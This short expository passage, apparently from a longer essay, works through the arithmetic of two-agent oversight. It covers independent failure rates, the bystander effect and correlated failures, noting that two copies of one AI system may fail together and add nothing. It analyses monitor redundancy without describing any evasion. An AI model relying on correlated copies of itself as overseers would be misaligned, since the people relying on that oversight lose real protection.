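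Whether oversight by two agents makes harm less likely depends on how the agents react to it. If one agent fails with probability 0.1, two independent agents with that failure rate both fail with probability 0.01. But each may take less care because the other is there, which is the bystander effect that critics of diffusion worry about. Two agents would still do better than one unless each failed more than about 32% of the time, since 0.32² is roughly 0.1. The benefit is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes, as two copies of one AI system might. If they always fail together, adding the second agent increases the number of responsible agents without making the harm less likely.
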